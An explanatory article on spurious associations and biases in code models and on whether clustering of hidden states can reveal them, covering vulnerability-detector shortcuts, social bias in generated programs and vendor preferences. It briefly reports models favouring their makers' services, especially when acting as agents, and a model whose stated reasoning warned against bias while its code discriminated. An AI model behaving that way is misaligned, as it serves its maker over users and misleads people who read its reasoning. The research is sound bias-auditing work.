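# Whether interpretability analyses of code models can surface biases and spurious learned associations

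## Code models, learned associations and what makes one a bias

A code model is a language model trained wholly or mostly on source code, or a general-purpose language model used for code. Programmers use these models to write and complete programs, look for bugs and judge whether a function contains a security flaw. The models learn from examples, and they can pick up incidental patterns as well as relevant ones. If one careless project supplies most of the vulnerable functions in a training set, a model can score well by recognising that project's naming habits instead of the flaws themselves, and testing it on similar data will not reveal this. Interpretability research examines the numbers inside a trained network to find out what the network has learned. Several groups have applied its methods to code models in the hope of finding such accidental associations. Whether they succeed depends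 partly on the methods and partly on what counts as a bias.

### From source text to hidden states

Before a code model processes a program, a tokeniser splits the text into short pieces called tokens, so that `memcpy(buf, src, n);` might become `mem`, `cpy`, `(`, `buf` and so on. The model looks up a list of numbers for each token and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention updates the numbers at each position with some information from other positions. The numbers for `buf` in a call to `memcpy` can therefore reflect a much earlier line that declared `buf` and set its size. A small network then transforms each position's numbers separately, and the results go to the next layer.

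A hidden state is the list of numbers that a model computes for one token at one layer, also called the token's representation or activation. CodeBERT, a 2020 model used in many experiments, has 12 layers with 768 numbers in each hidden state, so it computes 2,400 hidden states for a function of 200 tokens. The model produces its output from the top layer. This output may be a probability for every possible next token or, in a classifier, a single probability that the function is vulnerable.

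Training determines how each layer transforms its input. In pretraining, the model learns to predict tokens hidden from it in very large amounts of code. For a model that reads from left to right, this means minimising the average of −log p(token | the tokens before it). Fine-tuning trains the model further on a narrower task, for example on functions labelled "vulnerable" or "safe". Both stages favour any regularity that lowers the loss on the training data, regardless of why that regularity holds.

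A program also has a grammatical structure that a flat sequence of tokens does not show. A parser, the part of a compiler that reads source text, represents this structure as a syntax tree. For the line `if (n < 10) buf[n] = 0;` the root of the tree is an if-statement. One branch holds the condition, which splits into `n`, `<` and `10`. The other holds an assignment, which splits into the array access `buf[n]` and the constant `0`. Renaming `buf` to `q` throughout the program changes the labels on a few leaves but not the shape of the tree or what the program does. Such an edit is a meaning-preserving change. Other examples are declaring a variable that nothing uses and inserting a condition that can never hold, such as `if (5 != 5) return;`.

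Researchers rely heavily on such edits. If a rename changes a model's judgment of whether a function is safe, the judgment depended on something irrelevant to safety. This inference works only for tasks that concern what a program does. A model that writes documentation should use variable names, and renaming them removes information relevant to its task.

### A variable called buf

Let A be a feature of a program and Y a label. A and Y are spuriously associated in a dataset when P(Y | A) ≠ P(Y) for a reason unrelated to the task.

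In an invented dataset of 1,000 C functions, 500 are vulnerable. The name `buf` occurs in 200 functions, 160 of them vulnerable, so P(vulnerable) = 0.5 while P(vulnerable | `buf`) = 160/200 = 0.8. Among the 800 functions without the name, the proportion is 340/800 = 0.425. Labelling a function vulnerable exactly when it contains `buf` would be correct for 160 + 460 = 620 functions, compared with about 500 for random guessing. A classifier that outputs 0.8 when the name is present and 0.425 when it is absent reduces the usual training loss from 0.693 to 0.646. Although this reduction is small, training still favours using the name because it lowers the loss.

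Among other mistakes, the rule misclassifies the 40 safe functions that contain `buf`. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of spurious correlations, bases its formal definition on cases like these, where the same attribute occurs with more than one label, so a model that predicts the label from the attribute alone must get some examples wrong.

The association between `buf` and vulnerable code may not be spurious, since programmers give that name to buffers, and buffers are where overflows happen. The inequality clearly holds, so the answer depends on the definition's clause about the reason for it. *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) examines what happens without that clause, when every correlation between a single word and a label counts as spurious, as Gardner and colleagues had proposed for language data. Eisenstein's toy grammar of restaurant reviews shows that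 a word can predict a label without affecting it, and vice versa. If the reviewers happen to like pizza and dislike sushi, the word "pizza" predicts praise, although swapping one dish for the other in a given sentence leaves the sentiment unchanged. If writers negate equally often in praise and in complaint, "isn't" can predict nothing, although inserting it turns praise into complaint. The `!` operator in C could behave in the same way. It may be just as common in safe functions as in vulnerable ones, yet deleting it from `if (!valid) return;` can introduce a vulnerability. In real data nearly every word has some association with nearly every label, so P(Y | A) ≠ P(Y) excludes almost nothing, and Eisenstein concludes that only knowledge of the task can identify the associations that matter.

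Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, offer a way to use that knowledge, based on two quantities from the theory of causation. The probability of necessity is the chance that an example with feature A and label Y would lose the label if A were different. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that an example with neither would gain the label if one added A. A feature that scores low on both, like the director's name in a film review, is irrelevant. Even an ideal reader must use a feature with high necessity and low sufficiency, like the word "not", but only in combination with other features.

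Applying this to the invented dataset separates the name `buf` from the operation it usually accompanies, writing into a fixed-size block of memory. The name scores zero on both, because renaming the variable in a vulnerable function does not remove the vulnerability, and giving the name to a variable in a safe function does not create one. Removing the write does remove the overflow, although adding a write to a safe function is harmless if a check limits the length. Only the name is spurious, but the two almost always occur together in the training data. A model that gives high scores to functions containing `buf` may have learned either one, and the count of 160 in 200 is not enough to determine which.

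Relying on the name is not necessarily a fault, either. In *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, Bell and Wang (2024) read 65 papers to see how researchers decide that a correlation is spurious. Very few relied on a formal causal definition. The rest judged by whether the correlation is relevant to the task, whether it generalises to new data, whether a human would use it, or whether it does social or ethical harm. The name `buf` is not strictly relevant to the task, but it generalises as long as C programmers keep their naming habits, and a human reviewer short of time would sensibly check functions containing `buf` first. It could also do harm, because an attacker can defeat a detector that relies on names by changing them. Since the four standards can lead to different conclusions, an analyst who reports a bias should state which one they are using.

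*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020), a review of common errors in the field, counts buffer sizes in a public dataset of 39,757 code snippets, about 74% of which are labeled safe. Buffers of size 3 appear in safe code 75.7% of the time, roughly what chance predicts, while buffers of size 32 appear there in 115 of 116 cases, even though nothing about the number 32 makes code safe. The review concludes that VulDeePecker, a neural detector trained on these data, relies on such associations, because a method that scores each token's contribution to the verdict often ranked brackets, commas and number placeholders near the top. This conclusion is less certain than the count, because VulDeePecker's preprocessing replaces numbers with placeholders such as `INT1`, so the network could not have read the figure 32. It may well rely on some pattern of placeholders and punctuation,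 but that would be a different association from the one in the count.

### One project's style, and the length of a function

A vulnerability detector might learn how one project writes code. *VISION* (2025), a study of vulnerability detection, gives an example in which the line `int mode = aagprofile.mode;` appears just above a statement that uses `mode` as an index without checking its range. The flaw is the missing check, and the line above it is harmless. But if that line appears often enough in vulnerable training code, a model could learn to treat it as a warning sign.

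Li, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Unveiling Project-Specific Bias in Neural Code Models*, built a measure for associations of this kind. For a word w and a label l, they multiply p(l | w), the proportion of the word's occurrences that carry the label, by log(N/n), where N is the number of projects in the corpus and n is the number that contain the word. Suppose a corpus has 100 projects, and 80% of the occurrences of both `buf` and `aagprofile` are labeled vulnerable. If `buf` occurs in every project, it scores 0.8 × log 1 = 0, however well it predicts vulnerability. If `aagprofile` occurs in only one, it scores 0.8 × log 100, or about 3.7 with natural logarithms. Li and colleagues then fine-tuned CodeBERT and used integrated gradients, a technique that divides the credit for a prediction among the input tokens. The token with the most credit belonged to the project-specific vocabulary in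 69.1% of test samples in vulnerability detection and 12.8% in type inference, where the model predicts a variable's data type. This evidence is suggestive but not experimental, because computing the credit doesn't involve changing the names. Li and colleagues also tested CodeBERT on code from unfamiliar projects after a meaning-preserving attack, the kind that renames variables or inserts dead code, and they report a dramatic drop in performance. Because the projects were also new to the model, the edits may not account for the whole drop.

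A project's style is a reason foreign to the task when a detector is meant for unfamiliar code. This is less clear if a company trains a detector on its own repository and runs it only there, because its teams' habits may then be stable and informative. When the task is to identify who wrote a program, style is what the classifier should use. *Dos and Don'ts* also covers this task, with 1,632 files by 204 contestants in a programming competition. The contestants had pasted personal templates into their files, mostly code that the program never runs. Removing this unused code from the test files reduced the accuracy of two leading methods by 48%. The removal doesn't change what the programs do, so the drop shows that both methods depended on the templates. After retraining on cleaned files, the loss of accuracy shrank to 6% and 7%, which means that the files also contained a good deal of legitimate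 style.

Length is harder to classify. Long functions offer more room for mistakes, so an association between length and vulnerability isn't necessarily an accident of data collection. But length can't be changed by itself, so whether it is an irrelevant feature or a partial cause depends on what is added. Extra comments don't affect a function's safety, but another hundred lines of pointer arithmetic may. A test with harmless padding only measures whether the model reacts to length as such, which is probably the right thing to test in a security tool.

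None of the best-known experiments isolates length, but *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (Risse, Liu and Böhme, 2024) comes close. The researchers trained a simple classifier on word counts, which add up to the length of the code but carry no information about its order or structure. On the BigVul dataset it reached an F1 score, a measure that combines precision and recall, of 86%, against 96% for the best published detector. On Devign it reached 62% against 68%, but on DiverseVul only 11% against 48%. The researchers also examined 151 functions that really were vulnerable and found none whose flaw could be established without knowing how the rest of the program calls the function. If a detector's input lacks that evidence, a high score must come from something else.

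The experiment shows that one can exploit the datasets by counting words, but it does not prove that the leading published detectors do so. The paper acknowledges this in its results section, although its introduction says that the published detectors count words too.

### Five notions that are easy to run together

Any claim about bias has to respect several distinctions, including that last one. An association in the data is a fact about a collection of programs, so one can establish it without a model, as with the 160 in 200, which requires only counting.

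A feature is encoded if it can be recovered from a model's hidden states, whether or not the model uses it. One way to recover it is with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property from hidden states while the model stays fixed. Features can easily meet this definition. For example, the name `buf` is part of the input, so it would be surprising if the hidden states did not reveal it.

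A model uses a feature if changing only that feature changes the model's output. Another test is to remove the feature the model ought to be using. Das, Fabiha and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Learning the Right Features?*, made both kinds of edit to test five vulnerability detectors. Edits that altered the code but kept the flaw changed the verdict in only about 2% of cases, but edits that repaired the flaw left the verdict at "vulnerable" in about 84% of cases. The stable verdicts therefore seem to reflect insensitivity to the flaw more than robustness. When Das and colleagues added harmless code, such as print statements without variables or conditions that never hold, the share of vulnerable functions that graph-based detectors caught fell by up to 29%.

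A bias is a systematic dependence of a model's output on something that, by a stated standard, should not affect it. Biases most often come from shortcuts, which are spurious associations that the model relies on for its output.

An artefact is a pattern that the analysis itself produces, through its data sample, its tool or its labels. An analyst who draws all the vulnerable functions from one project and all the safe ones from another will find that their hidden states fall into two groups. The groups are real enough, but they may reflect the choice of projects and have nothing to do with how the model judges safety. (Security papers often write "artifact" for a quirk of the training data, which is an association in the data and a different matter.)

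### What a finding has to establish

Suppose an analyst reports that the hidden states of a model M reveal a bias concerning a feature A. The report is correct if all of the following are true.

1. In training, M learned an association between A and its output.
2. The association leaves a trace in M's hidden states that some method of analysis can recover.
3. The trace belongs to M; the analyst's sample, tool or labels did not create it.
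4. M's output depends on the association: change it, hold everything else fixed, and the output changes.
5. By a standard that the analyst states, M's output should not depend on A.

Together, these premises imply that the analysis has discovered a bias, but each can be false while others are true. Hidden states may reveal a function's length even in a network with random weights, because the length is present in the input. In that case, training has taught the network nothing. A model may be thoroughly biased without leaving a trace that a given method can find. A model may encode the author's project but not use it. A model may also depend strongly on buffer writes, with a clear trace in its hidden states, and that dependence may be justified.

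The premise about dependence is the hardest to establish from a model's internals. An analyst can change a name in the source text and leave everything else the same, but it is difficult to change the model's representation of that name without disturbing other information encoded in the same values. Joshi and colleagues found a version of this problem in language models. When they removed a necessary feature, such as negation, from the representation, performance dropped significantly because the model had been using that feature legitimately.

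### Biases found by testing outputs

The clearest evidence that code models have unwanted preferences comes from studies that did not examine the models' internals. For *Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), Rabbi, Ling and colleagues assembled 343 tasks about decisions on people, such as university admissions, licences and social benefits. In each task, the model receives a Python class for a person, with fields like `major` and `communication_skills` as well as `gender` and `religion`, and must write a method such as `suitable_for_journalist`. A test program then runs the method on people who are identical except for one sensitive field. If the answers differ, the method counts as biased. For example, one model wrote a method that accepted journalism majors unless they were transgender.

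The bias score is the percentage of runnable programs that are biased. Across seven demographic dimensions combined, it was 28.3% for CodeLlama-70b, 36.3% for Claude 3 Haiku, 40.1% for Google's codechat-bison and 60.6% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. None of these models is more recent than early 2024, so the figures are weak evidence about the models in use at the end of 2026. The scores also depend on the sampling temperature. Rabbi and colleagues used a setting of 1.0, which makes the output fairly random. At 0.2, CodeLlama's score rose to 65.2% and codechat-bison's fell to 19.4%, which reverses their order. Rabbi and colleagues call the bias a structural property of the model's weights. Some bias persists at every setting, which supports their view, but the size of the bias does not depend on the weights alone.

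Rabbi and colleagues also told the models to think step by step and take care to be fair. GPT-3.5's score rose from 60.6% to 72.7%, codechat-bison's rose by about 15 points, and the other two hardly changed. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Reasoning Shapes Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code?*, got the opposite result with nine open models, on tasks about hiring, college admission and medical treatment. They inspected each program's logic and counted the program as biased if it gave different scores to different groups. When the models reasoned before writing code, the average proportion of biased programs fell from 0.64 to 0.40. The two studies used different models, tasks and prompts, and Sun and colleagues' prompts didn't mention fairness.

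The change varied widely between models. CodeLlama-7B's bias fell from 0.78 to 0.21, while Qwen3-8B's rose from 0.60 to 0.64. Sun and colleagues also scored the quality of the code with an automatic checker. The four models whose bias fell most were the same four whose code got worse, in some cases drastically. CodeLlama-7B's quality score, for example, dropped from 0.47 to 0.14. A program without a working decision rule cannot favour anyone, so some of the reduction in bias may simply reflect broken code. Sun and colleagues did not separate this effect from real improvement.

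Code models can also prefer certain vendors. In *The Invisible Hand*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025) sent seven models 17,014 prompts covering 30 kinds of application that need an outside service, such as speech recognition. They used the Gini index to measure how concentrated the choice of provider was in responses to prompts that asked for new code. If n providers appear and x₁ to xₙ are how many times the models chose each, in ascending order, the index is Σ(2i − n − 1)xᵢ / (nΣxᵢ). It is 0 when all providers have equal shares, and 380/500 = 0.76 when five providers have counts of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 96. The median across models and applications was 0.80. In speech recognition, 98.6% of the responses from DeepSeek-V2.5 used Google's services. When a prompt already contained code that used one provider's service, the models replaced it with another provider's in 2% of cases without being asked.

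Concentration alone does not show bias, because a model that always picked the best service would also score close to the maximum for concentration, and there is little reason to want perfectly equal shares. Zhang and colleagues tried using market share as a standard. In cloud hosting, Amazon holds 32% of the market and Microsoft 23%, while the generated code used Amazon in over 30% of cases and Microsoft in 2%. Popularity alone does not explain that gap, and Zhang and colleagues could not determine the cause without access to the training data.

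In *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026) used a better standard of comparison, the choices of other models. They gave 20 integration tasks to ten models whose makers sell or are allied with relevant services, and to three control models whose makers have no such tie. For each affiliated model, they measured how often it chose services its maker sells or is allied with, then subtracted the rate at which the controls chose those services. This largely cancels out the effect of services that any model would pick because they are popular or well documented. Six of the ten models showed a significant excess, the largest being 18.8 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash. That excess grew to 39.2 points when the models worked as agents and built ten-file repositories. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose Google's services slightly less often than the controls did in single answers,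 but 16.3 points more often as an agent.

### What internals could add

All four studies analyse the models' output. Rabbi and colleagues ran the generated programs on varied inputs, while Sun and colleagues inspected the programs' logic. Either method can show that a program discriminates. Both groups also found that changing the prompts changed the amount of bias, but such comparisons do not show what inside the model led it to write a discriminating program. Catal and colleagues warn that their results are not evidence of an internal mechanism. An excess of 18.8 points could arise because Google's training data contain more examples of Google's services, or because the model represents which company made it and favours that company's products. The generated code might look the same in both cases, but the remedies would differ, and so would one's view of the model. A probe could test whether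 the model encodes which company made it while it chooses a service, and a causal test could show whether changing that information changes the choice.

A model's written reasoning does not reliably show whether its code is biased. Sun and colleagues quote a case in which the reasoning warned against bias and against disadvantaging certain groups, but the code that followed gave an extra point to applicants who were male or belonged to a minority.

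Another limit of output tests is that somebody must think of the feature first. Rabbi and colleagues chose seven demographic dimensions, and Zhang and colleagues listed services for 30 applications, so they would have missed a preference outside those lists. Similarly, anyone can test whether a detector depends on the name `buf` by renaming the variable, without access to hidden states, but only after suspecting the name. Clustering hidden states, which means grouping those that lie close together without using any labels, doesn't require choosing features in advance, so it might reveal a candidate that nobody had suspected.

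## Sorting hidden states into clusters

Clustering groups tokens that a model represents in similar ways, and an analyst then has to work out what the members of each group have in common. Sharma, Pungliya and colleagues (2025) applied a version of this method for source code, called Code Concept Analysis, to CodeBERT and two later models in *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models*. They propose that the clusters can help identify biases in what a model has learned. Whether they can depends on how the method forms the clusters and assigns meanings to them.

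### The method's origin in BERT

Dalvi, Khan and colleagues developed the approach for BERT, a language model trained on English text, in *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT* (2022). They clustered the hidden states of about 210,000 words from news articles into 1,000 groups. Three annotators examined 279 of the groups and found a recognisable relation among the words in 243 of them. Some groups reflected finer distinctions than the usual grammatical categories. For example, one contained decimal numbers used as percentages, and another contained those used for sums of money.

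Dalvi and colleagues already suggested that such clusters reveal biases. In one cluster, words for female relatives, such as "Moms" and "Granny", appeared with "housekeeper", "Maid" and "Nanny". The cluster also included "housekeeping" from a sentence about the good housekeeping of welfare staff, which mentions no woman. Other clusters grouped people's names by demography, and Dalvi and colleagues warned that a system for deciding on loans should not rely on the background of an applicant's name. These clusters are good examples of encoded associations, but the study did not test whether any output of BERT depended on them.

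Their algorithm, hierarchical clustering, starts with every word in its own group and repeatedly merges groups. It needs about 400 gigabytes of memory for 200,000 hidden states because it compares every pair. In *Scaling up Discovery of Latent Concepts in Deep NLP Models*, Hawasly, Dalvi and Durrani (2023) therefore tried K-means, which needs far less memory. On the same 245,000 words, 60.2% of the K-means clusters matched a part of speech, compared with 47.8% of the hierarchical clusters. Sharma and colleagues also chose K-means.

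### From programs to labelled clusters

The programs come from CodeNet, a public collection of solutions to programming problems. Sharma and colleagues report a sample of 30,000 snippets in the body of the paper but about 4,000 in an appendix. A parser called Tree-sitter splits each snippet into tokens, the model processes them, and a software library records each token's hidden state at each layer. Before clustering, Sharma and colleagues discard every token that occurs more than 15,000 times, such as `int`, `{` and `;`. About 310,000 tokens remain.

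K-means divides the hidden states x into K clusters C₁ to C_K and tries to minimise

Σₖ Σ_{x ∈ Cₖ} ‖x − μₖ‖²,

where μₖ is the average of the hidden states in cluster k. The algorithm begins with K provisional centres, often picked at random. It assigns each hidden state to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats both steps until the centres stop moving. The analyst chooses K. With K = 350, as here, an average cluster has nearly 900 members.

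The simplest labels come from the syntax tree, which gives every token a grammatical category such as "comparison operator". For a cluster C and a category H, the overlap is |C ∩ H| / |C|, the proportion of the cluster's tokens that belong to the category. A cluster is aligned with a category if their overlap reaches a threshold, usually 0.9. At that threshold, a cluster of 20 tokens must include at least 18 comparison operators to be aligned with that category. Alignment is the proportion of clusters that are aligned with some category, and coverage is the proportion of categories that have at least one cluster aligned with them. The overall score is the average of the two, a measure that Sharma and colleagues took from Hawasly and colleagues. Categories are easy to cover because the formula divides by the size of the cluster, not the size of the category. A cluster of ten `while` keywords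 covers the category even if thousands of other `while` keywords are in other clusters.

A parser records a token's grammatical category but not its purpose, so Sharma and colleagues also wanted semantic labels. Computer science students labelled 500 clusters by hand, and then a language model took over. The paper names this model as GPT-4o in some places and Gemini 2.0 Flash in another. The first prompts listed only the tokens, and the model labelled `<` an opening bracket when it was part of a type, as in `List<String>`. A longer prompt added the lines of code around the tokens and some worked examples. Sharma and colleagues then reduced 1,724 different labels to 43 standard tags. A single expert judged 95.8% of the new labels acceptable and preferred the model's semantic tags to the human ones in 83.2% of cases.

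The last step explains individual predictions in terms of clusters as well as tokens, using a technique for text models from *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* (2024). Integrated gradients, which Li and colleagues also used, picks out the tokens that together account for half of the total credit. A simple classifier, trained on the clustered tokens, then assigns each important token's hidden state to one of the 350 clusters.

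### What the clusters contain

Sharma and colleagues sort the clusters they found into three types. Lexical clusters contain tokens that look alike, such as the variable names `tab1`, `sum1` and `ans1`. Syntactic clusters contain tokens with the same grammatical role, such as `public`, `private` and `protected`. Semantic clusters contain tokens with related purposes. One contains the mathematical functions `abs`, `max`, `floor` and `pow`, and another contains `function` and `def`, the keywords that define functions in JavaScript and Python.

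Many clusters fit more than one description. At a threshold of 80%, 32.9% of clusters in the top layer of CodeBERT before fine-tuning consisted mostly of tokens with a shared prefix, and 30.6% consisted mostly of tokens with a shared suffix. The same layer also had high syntactic alignment, as shown in the following figures for a threshold of 90%. UniXcoder is a 2022 code model similar in design to CodeBERT, and DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite is a 2024 model that generates code.

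| Model | Aligned clusters, of 350 | Categories matched | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 328 | 36 | 0.719 |
| CodeBERT, fine-tuned to label syntax | 341 | 55 | 0.869 |
| CodeBERT, fine-tuned to detect compile errors | 306 | 25 | 0.611 |
| CodeBERT, fine-tuned to identify languages | 295 | 21 | 0.485 |
| UniXcoder | 96 | 5 | 0.172 |
| UniXcoder, fine-tuned to label syntax | 343 | 48 | 0.823 |
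| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 274 | 20 | 0.530 |

The score for CodeBERT in the first row is the average of 328/350 = 0.937 and a coverage of 0.5. A good part of this score could come from the tokens themselves rather than from grammar the model has learned. The word `public` has the same grammatical category almost everywhere, so an algorithm that only grouped identical strings would also produce aligned clusters. Clustering the hidden states of an untrained network would show how much alignment occurs without learning.

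More surprisingly, only 96 of UniXcoder's clusters were aligned, although fine-tuning on syntax raised the number to 343. Sharma and colleagues found that alignment generally declined in the deeper layers, especially sharply in UniXcoder. An analyst who examined only the top layer would conclude that UniXcoder represents little grammar, when much of it may be in other layers, and could miss a bias for the same reason.

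Fine-tuning on language identification reduced CodeBERT's coverage from 50% to 12.7%, but the second percentage is out of more than twice as many categories, because the categories for this task come from the grammars of six languages. The number of matched categories fell less sharply, from 36 to 21. Sharma and colleagues interpret the decline as a shift toward more abstract groupings that apply across languages, and manual inspection of some clusters supported this. They also write that only two or three clusters remained unaligned after this fine-tuning, but their table lists 55 at the 90% threshold, up from 22 before. Some of these may well contain abstract concepts, but a cluster can also fail to match a grammatical category because it is just a mixture.

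The semantic labels have a similar problem. Twenty-five tags covered the vast majority of clusters in all three models, and Sharma and colleagues take this as a sign that the models converged on the same concepts. Some of the convergence must come from the procedure, which used the same short list of tags for every model. Another 21 clusters fit none of the expected roles and were labeled "Unclear Behavioral Role".

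### A less-than sign in PHP

The character `<` best illustrates what clusters can add to an explanation. Suppose a model has to identify the language of a program, and integrated gradients attributes most of its prediction to a `<`. In `if (n < 10)` the character compares two numbers, in `List<String>` it introduces a type, and in `<?php` it opens a block of PHP code. The token alone doesn't show which of these uses the model has recognised. If the classifier assigns the token's hidden state to a cluster with `>`, `==` and `!=`, the model probably represents it as a comparison. In one of Sharma and colleagues' examples, the other members of the cluster showed that the `<` belonged to a PHP opening tag.

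This difference matters for studying bias. An opening tag is excellent evidence that a program is written in PHP, and a human reader would use it too. But nearly every language has comparison operators, so a model that relied on one to identify PHP might have learned a spurious association from the training data. When a token is ambiguous, looking up its cluster can suggest a specific hypothesis about what the model relied on.

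The cluster can't confirm the hypothesis because it only reflects which other hidden states the token's hidden state most resembles, and the model's prediction may depend on something else in that state. An analyst could test the hypothesis by editing the program, for instance replacing the comparison `n < 10` with the equivalent `10 > n`, and checking whether the predicted language changes.

### People's judgments of the explanations

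Sharma and colleagues asked three researchers with experience of programming languages to judge explanations of this kind. For each case, they said whether the most important token alone indicated the language, and whether the cluster helped with the prediction. The token was enough in 24.3% of cases. In another 37.0%, the token was not enough but the cluster helped. In the remaining 38.7%, the token was not enough and the cluster did not help.

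The annotators' agreement was moderate. Sharma and colleagues measured it with Fleiss' κ, which is (P − Pₑ)/(1 − Pₑ), where P is the observed rate of agreement between pairs of annotators and Pₑ is the rate expected by chance. The value was 0.577 for the question about the token and 0.525 for the question about the cluster. The annotators answered "yes" to the cluster question about half the time, so chance agreement on it was about 0.5, and two annotators agreed in roughly 76% of cases.

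The 37.0% is hard to interpret because the annotators saw an explanation of the cluster written by a language model that had been given the answer. Its prompt stated which language the code was in, then asked whether the cluster helps predict that language. A language model can usually find some connection between a list of tokens and the language named in its prompt. It can describe the same cluster of ordinary variable names as typical of Java or of C++, depending on which one the prompt names.

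There is some evidence that language models react to such information. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) asked five small open models to choose the better of two summaries with essentially the same content. Each summary had a label attributing it to a language model or an older program, and the models saw false labels first, then the true ones. When the models gave only a verdict and a short explanation, 76% to 85% of the verdicts changed after the labels were corrected. When they first had to write down evidence that they could not revise, only 5% to 22% changed. These figures don't transfer directly to explanations of code, and the false labels by themselves caused little movement toward the summaries those labels favoured. Still, the results suggest that an explanation written by a model that can already see the answer is weak evidence.

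The annotators found the cluster helpful in 48.6% of all cases. If 37.0 of those percentage points come from cases in which the token was not enough, the other 11.6 come from cases in which it was. The cluster would then have helped in 37.0/75.7 = 49% of the cases in which the token was not enough and 11.6/24.3 = 48% of the cases in which it was. One would expect a larger difference if clusters were supplying information that the token lacked. The similar rates would make sense if the explanations were about equally persuasive in both groups, although the numbers alone can't establish that.

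A better test would hide the language from both the explainer and the annotators, then ask the annotators to guess it from the token alone, from the token and its cluster, and from the token and a random cluster. Even then, the result would only show whether the cluster helps people guess the language, not whether the model used the same information.

### Whether clusters identify biases

Sharma and colleagues claim in their abstract that clusters can help to identify biases, but they do not confirm any specific bias. The clusters do provide candidates. The variables `tab1`, `sum1` and `ans1` have little in common except their last character, so a model that represents them similarly might also treat them similarly when it looks for errors. Renaming `sum1` to `total` in a set of programs would be an easy way to test this.

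Sharma and colleagues argue instead that important tokens often belong to coherent clusters, and that the model therefore relies on meaningful features rather than isolated artefacts. This doesn't follow, because a spurious association can be coherent too. A cluster of `aagprofile` and other names from the same project would be coherent, but a vulnerability detector that relied on it would have the kind of project bias that Li and colleagues looked for.

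Such a cluster might also be difficult to recognise. The language model is prompted to label the role that the tokens play in the code, and the 43 tags describe functions such as manipulating data or handling errors. If 800 of a cluster's 900 tokens came from programs by one author, and most of the tokens were variables that store text, the model would probably label the cluster "String Handling". That label would be true but would omit the more important fact that most of the tokens share an author. CodeNet includes structured metadata about its programs, so an analyst could count the sources that contribute to each cluster. The analyst could start with the 21 clusters of unclear role, since no functional description seems to fit them.

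Automatic labels are still useful for navigating hundreds of clusters. *Beyond Linear Concepts* (2026), a study of concepts in general language models, uses a language model to name its clusters but treats the names as hypotheses for inspection. It doesn't use the names when measuring how well the method discovers concepts, so a wrong name can't improve the score.

An example of confirmation comes from *SPELUNKA* (2026), which describes a method for finding unanticipated associations in models that process both images and text. Using photographs of faces, the researchers found that a model associated smiling with being a "good person". They also collected associations with the word "person" and checked them on a second set of photographs. Of the 15 associations they could compare, 14 had the same direction in both sets, so they are less likely to be artifacts of the first set. The researchers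 could also remove the association with smiling by changing the model's representations. An analyst studying a code model could similarly repeat the clustering on programs from another source, then test whether the suspicious cluster affects the model's output.

Yu, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts*, ran a test of the second kind on text models. They removed the direction of a cluster's average from the hidden state that the model uses for its decision, and measured how much the model's confidence changed. When they used K-means clusters and had the models detect toxic comments, the average change was 0.483 for RoBERTa, which was fine-tuned for the task, but only 0.050 for Llama 2, which received the task in a prompt. Finding a cluster is therefore weak evidence of how much the output depends on it. A large effect would not prove a bias either, since a toxicity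 detector ought to depend on its representation of insults.

### Choices that can hide or create a bias

Dropping tokens that occur more than 15,000 times is practical, since tokens like `;` would otherwise fill large clusters that reveal little. But shortcuts often involve these tokens. In the study of VulDeePecker, the tokens that most influenced the detector's predictions included brackets and commas, and Sharma and colleagues themselves cite evidence that code models rely on punctuation. A model might, for example, have learned to associate a particular arrangement of braces with code from one careless project. With the braces gone, no cluster could reveal this directly. The classifier that maps important tokens to clusters can only use the existing clusters, so if the most important token is a brace, the classifier will assign it to a cluster of other tokens.

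The filter can also make a model look more dependent on names than it is. Removing common keywords and punctuation leaves a higher proportion of variable names, so more of the clusters will be about names. About a third of the clusters in the filtered sample share a prefix, but the figure for all tokens could be lower.

A related limitation of K-means is that it tends to produce clusters of similar size. *Recovering the Zipfian Distribution in Unsupervised Term Discovery* (2026) finds this in recorded speech from three languages, where a few words are very common and most are rare. Methods that build clusters by joining nearby items recovered the distinct words better. Code also has a few very common tokens and many rare ones. Dropping the common ones reduces the imbalance but doesn't remove it, so a rare pattern may still end up inside a larger cluster. Hawasly and colleagues had found K-means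 better than hierarchical clustering at matching parts of speech, but those are broad categories, whereas a bias may involve only a few tokens.

The number of clusters, K, has a similar effect. Suppose 60 occurrences of `buf` from one project have slightly unusual hidden states. If the average cluster has 900 members, they will probably be grouped with the other buffers. With ten times as many clusters, they might form their own cluster, but 60 occurrences that differ for no interesting reason might do so too. A large K can also split one grammatical role into several clusters that happen to follow project boundaries, which would look like a bias even if the model didn't use the difference.

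Nobody has a reliable rule for choosing K in this setting. A common approach, the elbow method, is to plot the spread within clusters against K and find the point where adding clusters stops reducing the spread much. Sharma and colleagues found no clear bend in the curve and settled on 350 by trial. Dalvi and colleagues had the same difficulty and chose 1,000, and Hawasly and colleagues used 600. Checking whether the clusters are stable does not solve the problem. *Selecting the Number of Clusters K with a Stability Trade-off* (2020) shows that K-means can give the same answer every time even when K is too small. A suspected bias would be more convincing if it appeared at several values of K.

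### How stable the clusters are

Sharma and colleagues test whether their clusters survive meaning-preserving changes to the programs. They cluster the hidden states before and after a change and compare the results using the Jaccard similarity, |c ∩ c′| / |c ∪ c′|, which is the number of tokens two clusters share divided by the number found in either. An algorithm matches each old cluster with one new cluster to maximize the total similarity. The Cluster Sensitivity Index is 1 minus the average similarity of the matched pairs. It is 0 if the clusters don't change, and lower values mean more stable clusters.

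The paper's headline result is an average index of 0.288 across 14 values, 11 for edits to code and three for fine-tuned models. The edits alone average 0.312. Reordering statements has the largest effect, at 0.469. One edit has an index of zero, and the smallest nonzero value is 0.232, for negating Boolean expressions.

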